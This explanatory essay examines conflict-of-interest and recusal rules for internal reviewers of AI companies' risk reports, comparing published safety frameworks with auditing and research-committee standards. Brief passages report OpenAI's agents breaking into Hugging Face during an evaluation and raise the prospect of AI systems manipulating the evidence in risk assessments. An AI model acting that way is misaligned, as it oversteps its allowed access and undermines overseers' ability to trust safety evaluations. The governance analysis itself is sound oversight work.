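# Conflict-of-interest rules for internal reviewers of AI safety and research programmes, and what can stand in for an independent reviewer

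## How internal review works in an AI company, and where conflicts arise

In internal review, employees of an AI company check its risk assessments, safety evaluations or research programmes. These employees are internal reviewers, while an outside reviewer is a person or organisation that the company does not employ. Companies that build the most capable models rely heavily on internal review. Before they release a model, they test, among other things, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether their measures against misuse work. Employees design these tests, run them and interpret the results, and other employees check the conclusions.

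AI companies have practical reasons to keep review in-house, since much of the material is secret, specialists are scarce, and releases follow one another quickly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an interval of roughly 110 days between major models. The scarcity of specialists also creates conflicts of interest, because the employee best able to find a fault in a test is often the one who designed it. Conflict-of-interest rules determine when such an employee has to step aside and what the company may do if nobody suitable can take her place. The vocabulary for these rules comes mostly from accounting and from internal auditing, a discipline that dates back to the 1930s.

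### The path of a risk report

A risk report is a company's written assessment of the dangers its models pose and the measures it takes against them. In outline, specialists run the evaluations and draft the report, colleagues comment on it, an executive approves it, and the board is told of the decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out nearly this sequence, but the chief executive and a designated officer both approve the report. OpenAI's procedure adds an advisory step. At every stage someone may be judging their own work, though the work being judged differs from stage to stage.

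The process starts with the specialists who design the evaluations. An evaluation for biological danger consists of a set of tasks, a scoring rule, the number of attempts the model gets at each task, and a threshold score at which the company starts to treat the model as dangerous. Standards and methods for evaluating AI are still immature, as Gomez and colleagues point out, so the specialists choose all of these largely by their own judgement. They then write the passage of the report that explains how far readers can trust the results. They are already assessing their own design at this stage, though nobody would normally call it a review.

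Colleagues then read the draft and look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. A colleague from another team may be new to the evaluation, while one from the same team may have written half the tasks. People also change jobs within a company, so a commenter may be reading about a threshold that she set a year ago in a previous role. A list of commenters and their current job titles will not show this past involvement, so the company needs a record of who decided what.

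At OpenAI a group of senior staff stands between the drafters and the executives. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends the safeguards that a model needs, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group also reviews the reports on a model's capabilities and on its safeguards and assesses the risk that remains, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A leader who sits in a group of this kind may head the department that wrote the report under discussion. (The details may change: OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).)

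The approving executive accepts the risk report and decides on training or release. This executive probably ran none of the tests, but may well have set the release date, allotted staff and computing time to the evaluation team, and accepted the previous report. If the new report contains evidence that a model the executive approved earlier was more dangerous than the company believed, the same executive has to decide whether that evidence is good enough to include.

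Board members are furthest from the tests, but they may have approved the strategy and budget behind the release, and they depend on executives for much of what they know. If they receive the report only after the company has approved the release, the decision will be harder to change than a proposal would have been.

Research programmes raise the same problem, though their review is less formal. A team leader proposes a line of work, peers comment, and a research director grants the computing time. When the programme comes up for renewal a year later, the same director is judging the results of her own decision.

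### Independence, objectivity and assurance

The rules make little sense unless one separates independence from objectivity, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. Independence depends on the reviewer's position. The *Glossary Comparison* (2024) from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body that writes the international standards for internal audit, defines it as freedom from conditions that may impair an audit function's ability to work without bias. Such conditions include who sets a reviewer's pay, who can dismiss her and whom she reports to. Objectivity is an unbiased attitude towards the matter under review.

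Independence and objectivity can exist separately. An evaluator whose manager badly wants the release may still judge the model fairly, even though she is not independent. An outside academic who has built a career on the claim that AI models are useless to weapon-makers is independent of the company, but may be unable to weigh a result that contradicts him. Rules still focus on a reviewer's position because other people can observe it, whereas nobody can inspect a state of mind. According to the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), an independent position supports a reviewer's ability to stay objective.

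Accountants' rules define independence differently. The code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) divides it into "independence of mind" and "independence in appearance", and so do the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) standards for government audits. Independence of mind is close to what internal auditors call objectivity.

A conflict of interest is an interest, relationship or past role that may influence, or appear to influence, a reviewer's judgement. A reviewer can have one without having done anything wrong or reached a wrong conclusion. An impairment goes further. It is a loss of objectivity, either in fact, when the judgement is affected, or in appearance, when an informed observer would expect it to be. For appearance, IESBA uses the test of a reasonable and informed third party, who weighs all the facts that the professional knows or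 ought to know and has enough expertise to understand them, but need not belong to the profession. In an AI company, this could be a university scientist who has read the full history of an evaluation. The suspicions of a stranger who knows only the reviewer's job title would carry little weight.

One remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, which means stepping aside from all or part of a review. Another is a cooling-off period, the time that must pass after someone leaves a role before they may review work done in it; internal auditors use 12 months. A safeguard is a measure that reduces a threat to a reviewer's objectivity, such as having a colleague from outside the team check the work. A compensating control is meant to achieve what a missing control would have, and here the missing control is the independent reviewer. A second reader is a safeguard when the company adds them to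 a review that a suitable person leads, but a compensating control when the company has no suitable person and uses two readers in the hope that they will suffice.

Assurance differs from advice in that it includes a statement, backed by evidence, that controls work. The statement is meant to give confidence to people who rely on it, such as directors or regulators. A biologist who suggests that the evaluation team give the model more attempts is advising. If she then signs a statement to the board that the evaluation would detect a dangerous model, she is giving assurance, and the board may act on her word without looking further. The IIA therefore lets an auditor advise on an activity she used to run, provided she discloses the possible impairment, but is much stricter about assurance.

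AI companies do not yet have much assurance in this full sense. Gomez and colleagues see little evidence that their assurance extends beyond particular technical claims to company-wide governance or compliance with their own safety frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, to which many developers have committed, moves towards fuller assurance by requiring a company to assign responsibility for assessing its risk management and to have the results reported to its board or an equivalent body.

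### The kinds of threat

Auditors use "threat" to mean a circumstance that could lead to an impairment. IESBA sorts threats into five categories and GAO into seven. The two lists overlap considerably, and all five of IESBA's categories have counterparts in an AI company.

Financial interest is the most familiar source of conflict. IESBA's examples for employees include holding a financial stake in the employer and taking part in incentive pay. A reviewer who owns shares that will rise if a release succeeds stands to gain from a favourable risk report. If a company pays its staff partly in shares, every internal reviewer has this interest, even those with no other tie to the work.

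Self-review means judging work or decisions for which one was responsible. An evaluation designer who confirms, a year later, that she gave the model enough attempts is reviewing herself. The IIA describes the danger as a lack of critical perspective, which leads people to overlook their own mistakes. IESBA's definition is wider and includes relying on earlier judgements by anyone in the same organisation, which, taken literally, would cover almost everything an internal reviewer does. A reviewer can remove a financial interest by selling her shares, but she cannot undo having set a threshold, so she can only leave the review to someone else or work under safeguards.

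Familiarity arises from long or close relationships. Two researchers who have built evaluations together for five years will tend to trust each other's shortcuts, and one may approve a scoring rule that she would have questioned in a stranger's work. The risk is greatest in small fields, where most qualified people have worked together.

IESBA's code classifies pressure from superiors as an intimidation threat and gives the example of an accountant who faces dismissal over a disagreement. Most pressure is subtler. GAO lists unreasonable limits on the time for a review, interference in pay and promotion, and the authority to overrule what a reviewer writes. It also lists a structural threat, which exists when the reviewing function is in the reporting line of the area under review. An evaluation lead whose manager has promised a release date is in this position even if the manager never mentions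 the date. In August 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which drew on a Financial Times report that OpenAI disputes. Whether such a reporting line puts pressure on a reviewer depends on what the person at the top of it has at stake in the release.

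The advocacy threat arises when someone has promoted a project for so long that she can no longer assess it. A researcher who persuaded the company to fund a programme, defended it in meetings and recruited its staff is poorly placed to say that it has failed. IESBA allows employees to promote their employer's legitimate aims as long as they say nothing false or misleading, so ordinary loyalty is not a problem. GAO's related category, bias, covers strong preconceptions about a programme's aims, which can work for or against a project. A reviewer who campaigned inside the company against a release may be as unfit to judge the risk report as one who campaigned for the release.

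GAO's remaining category covers auditors who take on management functions, such as voting on a committee that sets policy. An evaluation lead at an AI company would have a similar conflict if they voted on releases and later reviewed whether the release process was sound.

These threats often occur together, and GAO requires auditors to assess them both individually and in combination, because several mild threats can add up to a serious one.

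### An invented case

In this invented case, an AI company plans to release a model in six weeks. The risk report depends on an evaluation of whether the model could help someone produce a biological weapon. The company wants a reviewer to check that evaluation before the executive approves the report, and it has five candidates.

| Candidate | Tie to the biology evaluation | Knows the biology | Main threat or obstacle |
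|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Led it until seven months ago; chose its danger threshold and the number of attempts per task | Yes | Self-review |
| Reviewer B | Built it with A | Yes | Self-review and familiarity |
| Reviewer C | Runs it now and reports to the approving executive | Yes | Self-review and pressure |
| Reviewer D | None | No | Lack of expertise |
| Outside expert | None | Yes | Needs eight weeks to be cleared for access |

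A's two choices can decide the result, even though they sound like technical details. Suppose that a model has a 5% chance of solving a given task on one attempt, that attempts are independent, and that one success counts as solving the task. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then 1 − 0.95^k, which is about 40% for ten attempts and 64% for twenty. If every task in the set is like this one and the threshold is half the tasks, the company can expect the same model to score below the threshold with ten attempts and above it with twenty.

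A reviewer who only confirms that the team followed its protocol would therefore miss the most important question, which is whether the protocol was right. D could check that the protocol was followed and do the arithmetic above, but cannot judge whether the tasks resemble the hard steps in making a weapon, or how many attempts a determined attacker would make. A, B and C can judge both, but A and B would be assessing their own design, and C would be assessing an evaluation that she runs, under an executive who is waiting for the answer. The outside expert has the knowledge and did not design or run the evaluation, but could not start reading until gaining access two weeks after the planned release.

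There are four main positions on this kind of problem. Supporters of fixed bars would exclude anyone with recent responsibility for the evaluation, regardless of her character or reasons. Supporters of case-by-case judgement would examine what A, B and C each decided and whether those decisions impair this review. A third group would keep the expert in the review but add safeguards, such as disclosing her role and appointing a second reader. Advocates of outside review would give the task to someone the company does not employ, and would have the company adjust its timetable to allow for this.

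## What AI companies' published rules say about their own reviewers

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess dangerous models and who approves the result. None of the editions discussed below contains a recusal rule for internal reviewers, although a safety framework would be a natural place for one. Anthropic comes closest. It has detailed conflict-of-interest rules for outside reviewers but does not extend them to its own staff.

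Companies revise these documents often, so the date of each edition matters. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described further voluntary steps that the company hopes to formalise.

A gap in a published framework is also weak evidence about what a company does in private. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements outside its policy's scope in separate documents, and most large employers have internal codes that outsiders never see. Nasdaq requires listed companies to adopt a code of conduct that covers conflicts of interest, so Anthropic will need one if it lists there. Such codes usually cover gifts, investments and relatives, and seldom cover an employee reviewing a test whose threshold they once chose. "No rule published" therefore means only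 that the company's public framework contains no such rule, not that the company would let Reviewer A, from the invented case, check the biology evaluation she designed.

### Anthropic's approval procedure

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, colleagues comment on the draft risk report. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. The two officials decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about training and release. After approving the report, they send it, the comments and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect a majority of the company's directors.

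The board and the Trust must also approve the report in one situation, when the decision to go ahead depends largely on what the policy calls a marginal risk analysis. This is the argument that AI systems across the industry pose a high risk, but Anthropic's own models add little to the danger that competitors already create. If the two executives conclude instead that the risk is low in absolute terms, their approval is enough. The more reassuring finding therefore gets the lighter review, which is sensible if the finding is sound but gives little protection if the executives have misjudged the risk.

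The policy also requires Anthropic to review its own decisions in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. Between reports, the company may start using a new model internally. The next report must explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable given new information. It must also cover noteworthy departures from the protective measures described in the previous report. The chief executive and the Officer approve this account, although they may have made the decisions it assesses. The policy does not require either to step aside from that part of the report or to appoint a substitute.

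In an earlier retrospective, published in October 2024, Anthropic reported on its first year under the policy and listed four areas in which it had not fully met the letter of its requirements. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try a task several times and keeping the best answer. An omission like this could reverse the result in the invented case. Anthropic judged that the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low, and that all the lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

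That judgement may well have been right, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing lapses that outsiders would have struggled to discover. But the company set the requirements, missed them, assessed how much the misses mattered and then relaxed one of them. In its public account, Anthropic does not say who made the assessment or whether they had worked on the evaluations.

Such judgements have since become harder to check. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A reviewer's past involvement matters more when an assessment is subjective than when anybody can recalculate a score.

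The policy's main safeguard at this stage is wide readership inside the company. At least 200 employees must receive the final report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, the policy promised the full text to everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic narrowed the group because some information is both important to the assessment and highly sensitive, and because the company is growing. The readers of the full text can include people who had no part in the work, but the executives have already approved the report by then, and none of the readers is assigned to challenge it.

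### Conflict rules that apply only to outsiders

Anthropic's requirements for outside reviewers are far more exact. Section 3.6.1 of the policy asks for people who understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and who have reason to be candid. A team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies would not qualify. Reviewers must also be free of conflicts of interest, and the policy lists the minimum that this involves:

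- The reviewing organisation has no financial interest in Anthropic.
- The individuals who conduct the review, and everyone above them in their organisation's reporting chain, have no financial interest in Anthropic.
- None of these individuals has a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic, which covers family members, romantic partners and people who share a home.

Anthropic must consult its board about the choice of reviewer and get the Trust's approval. The Trust gained this power in April 2026, along with the power to request an outside review of all or part of a risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) repeats the financial condition for the evaluators to whom it now gives employee-like access: they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

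The policy has no comparable rule for employees who draft, comment on or approve the report. Its appendices cover competitors and the company's older system of safety levels, and its changelog doesn't show Anthropic adding or removing a recusal rule. Some difference between the two groups is unavoidable, because all employees have a financial interest in their employer and a ban on such interests would leave hardly anyone to write the report. A ban on close relationships would be easier to apply. Anthropic would lose at most one reader by asking an employee not to review her partner's evaluation.

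Anthropic's minimum list for outside reviewers also omits past responsibility for the work under review, which is the conflict that matters most in the invented case. Suppose Reviewer A leaves the company, sells her shares and joins a nonprofit evaluator, which then sends her back to assess the biology evaluation she once led. The list names financial and personal ties, so she meets every item if she has no close relationship with anyone at the company. The policy also sets no cooling-off period. Its general requirement to be free of conflicts could still exclude her, but somebody would have to notice her past role and decide that it counts as a conflict.

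One could defend the arrangement as a division of labour, in which employees provide knowledge and outsiders provide independence, but only if outside review takes place when it is needed. Anthropic does want the outsiders' judgements to carry weight with both the public and its own staff. Its policy requires outside review only when the Trust requests it, or when a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. The Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted, so the others can still do so if the Officer refuses.

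The finding about capability is harder for anyone else to make. The policy's threshold is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a document about the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, gave the view, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold.

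Both statements can be true, since one concerns the company's overall progress and the other a single model. But they leave it unclear whether the next heavily redacted risk report must be reviewed by an outsider. The review is compulsory if the finding about the company's progress makes its current models "highly capable", but may not be if each model must cross the threshold individually. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides questions of interpretation and also approves the report.

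Informed people can disagree about such thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's involvement also shows that Anthropic seeks outside comment more often than its policy strictly requires, so the unclear wording has probably had little practical effect so far.

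Outside review also tends to come late in the process. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments may therefore appear 37 days after the board receives the report, which executives have already approved by then. Anthropic hopes to hold the outside review before the board's and may later require this. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, finds that the risk reports "still largely rely on self-reporting".

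Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes an internal review by Claude, the company's own AI model, of the assessment of misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Claude may find errors that people missed, but this review cannot supply the missing independence because Claude models are also the subject of the assessment. Anthropic also recommends that, once AI systems can automate research, developers across the industry carefully examine whether those systems have manipulated the evidence, since they may then produce much of the analysis behind risk assessments.

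### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The Officer's post combines several roles that auditors would prefer to separate. The Officer interprets the policy, approves decisions on training and release, and receives reports that the company has broken it. The Officer also proposes changes to the policy, checks major contracts against it, and oversees the staff and money used to carry it out. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

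Some of this makes sense, because a person who knows the policy well can apply it consistently, and one who approves releases has the authority to make it effective. But it becomes a problem when an employee disputes one of the Officer's own decisions. Suppose the Officer decides a redacted report does not need outside review, and approves it. An employee who has read the full text believes the public version hides something a safety researcher would need. If she complains to the Officer, the person who interpreted the rule and approved the report will also handle her objection.

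The policy gives her other ways to report a concern. Staff can report anonymously or under their own names, and the available recipients must include at least one executive who does not report to the Officer. If the complaint is about the Officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the person who complained from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company found unsubstantiated, and must hear promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

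These provisions offer real protection by ensuring that a director learns of a complaint against the Officer. They do not amount to recusal, because the policy does not bar the Officer from taking part in the investigation or helping to decide whether the complaint is substantiated. The policy also does not require the director to come from outside the company's management. The wording about "conduct" is unclear too. An employee who thinks the Officer has misread a definition may not regard this as misconduct, so her complaint could follow the ordinary route. The policy has no similar clause for complaints about the chief executive, who approves risk reports jointly with the Officer.

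Anthropic has a separate procedure for such reports, which it released internally in February 2026 and published in March. Anthropic says the new version adds reporting channels and lets employees make informal inquiries about possible violations. These inquiries should help with disputes over interpretation, because an employee can ask, without accusing anyone, whether a decision was consistent with the policy.

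Two other checks cover the policy as a whole. Anthropic regularly reviews its own implementation of it, and about once a year it commissions a third party to assess whether the company followed the main procedures. The third party does not assess whether the substantive judgements were right. In the invented case, it could establish that colleagues had commented on the biology evaluation and that two executives had approved the report, but it would not consider whether ten attempts per task were enough.

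Much therefore depends on the board, the last resort inside the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to prepare for a public share sale, prompted press coverage of the company's governance. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a board committee for safety and risk whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive. The July policy assigns duties to the board in general but none to this committee by name.

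The same report describes how Anthropic uses an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to place its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the board's nominating committee. That committee does not review risk reports. Anthropic is much stricter with outside reviewers, whom it would disqualify for having a sibling at the company.

The Trust's independence also has limits. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. This is one commentator's reading of a complicated structure, but if it is correct, people whose work the outside reviewers assess could overrule the body that approves those reviewers.

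### OpenAI's advisory group and the Altman episode

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lets the chief executive, or someone he designates, reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Company leadership also appoints the group's chair and members. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them. A member who expects to recommend against a release knows that the person who wants the release may decide whether she keeps her seat. This weakens her independence in the sense auditors use, though it does not make her advice biased.

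The framework has no recusal rule for the group's members, so it doesn't require a department head who sits on the group to leave the room or give up her vote when the group discusses her department's report. The group can work around this by asking independent experts for an opinion on the evidence it receives, but it doesn't have to. Employees can also raise concerns about violations under a separate company policy, and OpenAI promises to investigate them.

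The clearest conflict of interest in OpenAI's review structure was on the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to examine the company's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board. Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, so he was helping to review the company he ran. Under the framework of the time, company leadership made the decisions that the board was meant to oversee.

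In September 2024 OpenAI turned the committee into what it called an independent oversight body, and Altman was no longer a member. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. OpenAI said the committee would receive briefings on the evaluation of major models and could, with the full board, delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

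OpenAI removed the conflict by changing the committee's membership. This was more thorough than recusal from individual decisions would have been, since a chief executive has a stake in nearly everything such a committee discusses. But the company did not turn this reasoning into a general rule, though it would also apply to any senior employee who sits on the Safety Advisory Group and manages work that the group reviews. The 2025 framework, published seven months later, did not address such cases.

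The committee's position became more formal when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business in October 2025. Under conditions announced by Delaware's attorney general, the committee remained part of the nonprofit that controls the company and kept the power to halt a release. Kolter, the committee's chair, would sit on the nonprofit's board and attend meetings of the company's board only as an observer. This gives him some distance from the directors responsible for the commercial business.

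In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. By August, OpenAI was revising its framework. That month, the company said its research leaders report to the head of safety. This may protect them from managers whose main concern is the release date. But if the head of safety also takes part in the advisory group's discussions of their reports, he is judging work he is responsible for. Changing reporting lines cannot resolve that conflict without a rule on who may take part in those discussions.

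OpenAI has been more explicit about outside assessors. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites OpenAI's position that AI companies and their assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. A similar disclosure for each member of the advisory group would take little effort, and would at least let the chief executive and the board committee see which recommendations came from people with a stake in the work.

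### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under the February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company draws up a response plan when a model comes close to a dangerous level of ability. Standing corporate governance bodies review and approve the plan, such as a DeepMind council on the safety of highly capable AI, a DeepMind council on responsibility and safety, and a Google council on trust and compliance. The September 2025 edition still requires a governance body to find the company's safety argument adequate before release, and extends this requirement to some large-scale uses inside the company.

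A council can dilute the influence of a member who is judging her own work, but how much depends on who else sits on it and whether they can challenge her. If only one member understands the biology and the rest defer to her, the group's approval may be no more than her own opinion. The framework has no recusal rule that would reveal such a case, though it allows the company to bring in external evaluators when it wants more evidence about a model's abilities.

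Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, the relevant research and product teams review a model, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. This brings both the developers' knowledge and their interest in the outcome into the review. Meta consults outside experts when it works out how someone might misuse a model, but the framework does not provide for them to replace an employee who has a conflict of interest.

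xAI's August 2025 framework puts more weight on individual responsibility. It provides for risk owners, employees responsible for reducing the risks in a particular area. This makes it clear whom to ask when a safeguard fails. It also makes self-review likely, because a risk's owner is the obvious person to report on whether the measures against it work. The lack of an approval sequence as detailed as Anthropic's adds to that likelihood.

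### Commitment 8 of the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer than any of these frameworks to separating the roles within a company. Its Commitment 8 covers responsibility for systemic risk, the code's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 8, and Meta declined to sign.

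Under the commitment, a company divides responsibility into four parts:

- **Oversight** of the company's risk processes belongs to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks belongs to executives, who manage them and respond to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring** belong to at least one executive who is not also responsible for activities that may create the risk, such as research and product development.
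- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit, who informs the board or an equivalent body whether the company's risk processes are adequate.

The rule on support and monitoring bars an executive who runs research from the monitoring role, however fair-minded she is. The companies' own frameworks have no structural bar of this kind. The rule need not affect Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, because the company may assign the monitoring role to somebody else.

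The code defines the assurance role more loosely. An internal audit function or its equivalent should support the person who holds the role, with outside assurance where appropriate. A company is presumed to have met its duty if it makes all four assignments in a way that suits its models' risks, which leaves room for other arrangements. Under the same commitment, companies should also give staff who assess risk enough independence to do so without bias.

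These provisions cover a person's current post but not their past work. A company could appoint a head of assurance who has no current role in research but who designed the biology evaluation a year earlier. Commitment 8 sets no cooling-off period for her and does not require her to hand the review of that evaluation to someone else. It would, however, give the board someone whose job is to report whether the company's review process is adequate, and who could point out that the process has no recusal rule.

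### The published rules compared

"None published" in the table applies to the edition named in the first column. The last column gives the nearest available substitute for a reviewer with a conflict, but no company presents it as an automatic replacement.

| Company and edition | Reviewing body | Recusal rule for internal reviewers | Who decides | Substitute route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts and commenting colleagues | None published; detailed conflict rules for outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if the case leans on competitors' risk | Outside review, compulsory in limited circumstances; a director also receives complaints about the Officer |
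| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | None published; the chief executive left the board's safety committee in 2024 | Chief executive or a person he designates; the board may reverse the decision | Independent expert opinion, if the group asks for it |
| Google DeepMind, February and September 2025 | Corporate governance bodies, including internal councils | None published | The relevant governance body | External evaluators, if the company wants more evidence |
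| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | None published | A leadership team | None specified; outside experts advise on possible misuse |
| xAI, August 2025 | Risk owners for particular areas | None published | No detailed approval sequence | None specified |

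## The case for fixed bars on reviewing one's own work

Supporters of fixed bars would decide whether Reviewer A may check the biology evaluation by looking at her former job and the date she left it, without having to judge whether she is honest or careful. She led the evaluation until seven months ago, so they would not let her review it.

A reviewer who has lost critical distance from her own work would need that same distance to notice the loss. If A no longer sees why ten attempts per task might be too few, she will probably also see nothing wrong with her confidence in the number. She will sincerely say that she can be objective, and so will a colleague who really can be. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all reviewers in A's position are biased, and that 90% of the biased ones and 95% of the others declare themselves fit. The biased share among those who declare themselves fit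 is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.475), or about 49%, so the company learns almost nothing by asking.

The company could instead ask A's manager whether A is fit to review the work. But six weeks before a release, the manager has a strong reason to say yes, since saying no may delay it. A rule that the company wrote a year earlier, when nobody knew whose review it would disrupt, is largely free of that pressure. This is perhaps the strongest argument for a fixed bar, because it holds even if A knows her own biases well.

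Other people must also be able to see that the company followed the rule. A director or a regulator can compare the date A left the evaluation team with the date of the review. If the company instead reports that it looked for bias and found none, they cannot check this in the same way. A fixed bar is also easier on A, who can step aside without anyone suggesting that her judgement is poor.

The bar will sometimes exclude someone who would have judged the work fairly. Its supporters accept this because an undetected danger in a biology evaluation could do far more harm than a late or less expert review.

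### Standard 2.2 of the internal audit standards

Standard 2.2 of the IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards, published in 2024, sets a bar of this kind for internal auditors in two consecutive sentences, both mandatory. Under the first, auditors must not assess specific activities they were previously responsible for, however long ago that was. Under the second, an auditor's objectivity is presumed to be impaired if she provides assurance on an activity she was responsible for within the previous 12 months.

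It is less clear how the ban and the 12-month period fit together. On a literal reading, the ban is permanent, and the 12 months are only the period in which impairment is taken as given. On a cooling-off reading, the ban lasts 12 months, and the opening sentence states the principle behind it. The commentary that accompanies the standard gives some support to the cooling-off reading. According to the commentary, the staffing rules are meant to keep out auditors who were "recently responsible" for any aspect of the activity, and "recently" would be an odd word for a permanent ban. But the commentary describes preferred practice and is not mandatory.

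| Time since A led the evaluation | Literal reading | Cooling-off reading |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | A must step aside; impairment presumed | A must step aside; impairment presumed |
| 13 months | A must still step aside, though the presumption has ended | A may review, unless there is an actual or apparent impairment |
| 30 months | A must still step aside if it is the same activity | A may review, subject to the same check |

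The two readings give the same result at seven months. The standard has no procedure for rebutting the presumption, so A cannot rely on her good record to stay in the review, though she may still advise on the evaluation.

At 13 months they differ. Even if the rule is read as a cooling-off period, the end of the presumption does not prove that A is objective, and auditors must still avoid or mitigate actual, potential and perceived impairments, so somebody has to look at her case. If the only concern is how her involvement would appear, the head of internal audit may explain to management why the risk is small, record the decision and go ahead.

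By 30 months, whether the evaluation has changed matters more than how much time has passed. If the company still uses the threshold A chose, anyone who reviews the evaluation is reviewing her decision. If other people have since replaced the tasks, the scoring rule and the threshold, the evaluation is arguably no longer the "specific activity" for which she was responsible, so she could take part even under the literal reading.

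The literal reading fits the text better, because optional commentary cannot shorten a mandatory ban. It also suits AI evaluations better, because a reviewer who chose a threshold would still be judging their own decision a year later. The cooling-off reading is easier to administer, which may be why people often remember the standard as a 12-month rule.

The IIA's standard covers only people who provide internal audit services. A researcher who comments on a colleague's draft risk report isn't providing one, so an AI company would have to adopt the bar for its safety reviewers. If the company gave the assurance role in the EU code to an audit function that follows the IIA's standards, the bar would already apply to those auditors. That would partly fill the gap that Commitment 8 leaves on past work.

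### Research committees and the meaning of recusal

US rules for research committees apply the bar on reviewing one's own work project by project and set no cooling-off period. Federally funded research on human subjects generally needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee of at least five people. Many IRB members work for the institution whose research they review, as internal reviewers at an AI company do, but at least one member must have no affiliation with it.

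Under section 46.107 of title 45 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, no member of an institutional review board (IRB) may take part in the initial or continuing review of a project in which she has a conflicting interest, "except to provide information requested by the IRB". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the same bar in its own regulations. Because the bar covers continuing review, a member with a conflict cannot vote later on whether the project should go on. A similar rule at an AI company would stop a research director from deciding whether to renew a programme she had championed, though she could still present its results.

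Committees for animal research follow a nearly identical rule. The eCFR's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)* section gives being "personally involved in the activity" as an example of a conflicting interest. It also bars a member with a conflicting interest from counting towards the quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present for a valid vote.

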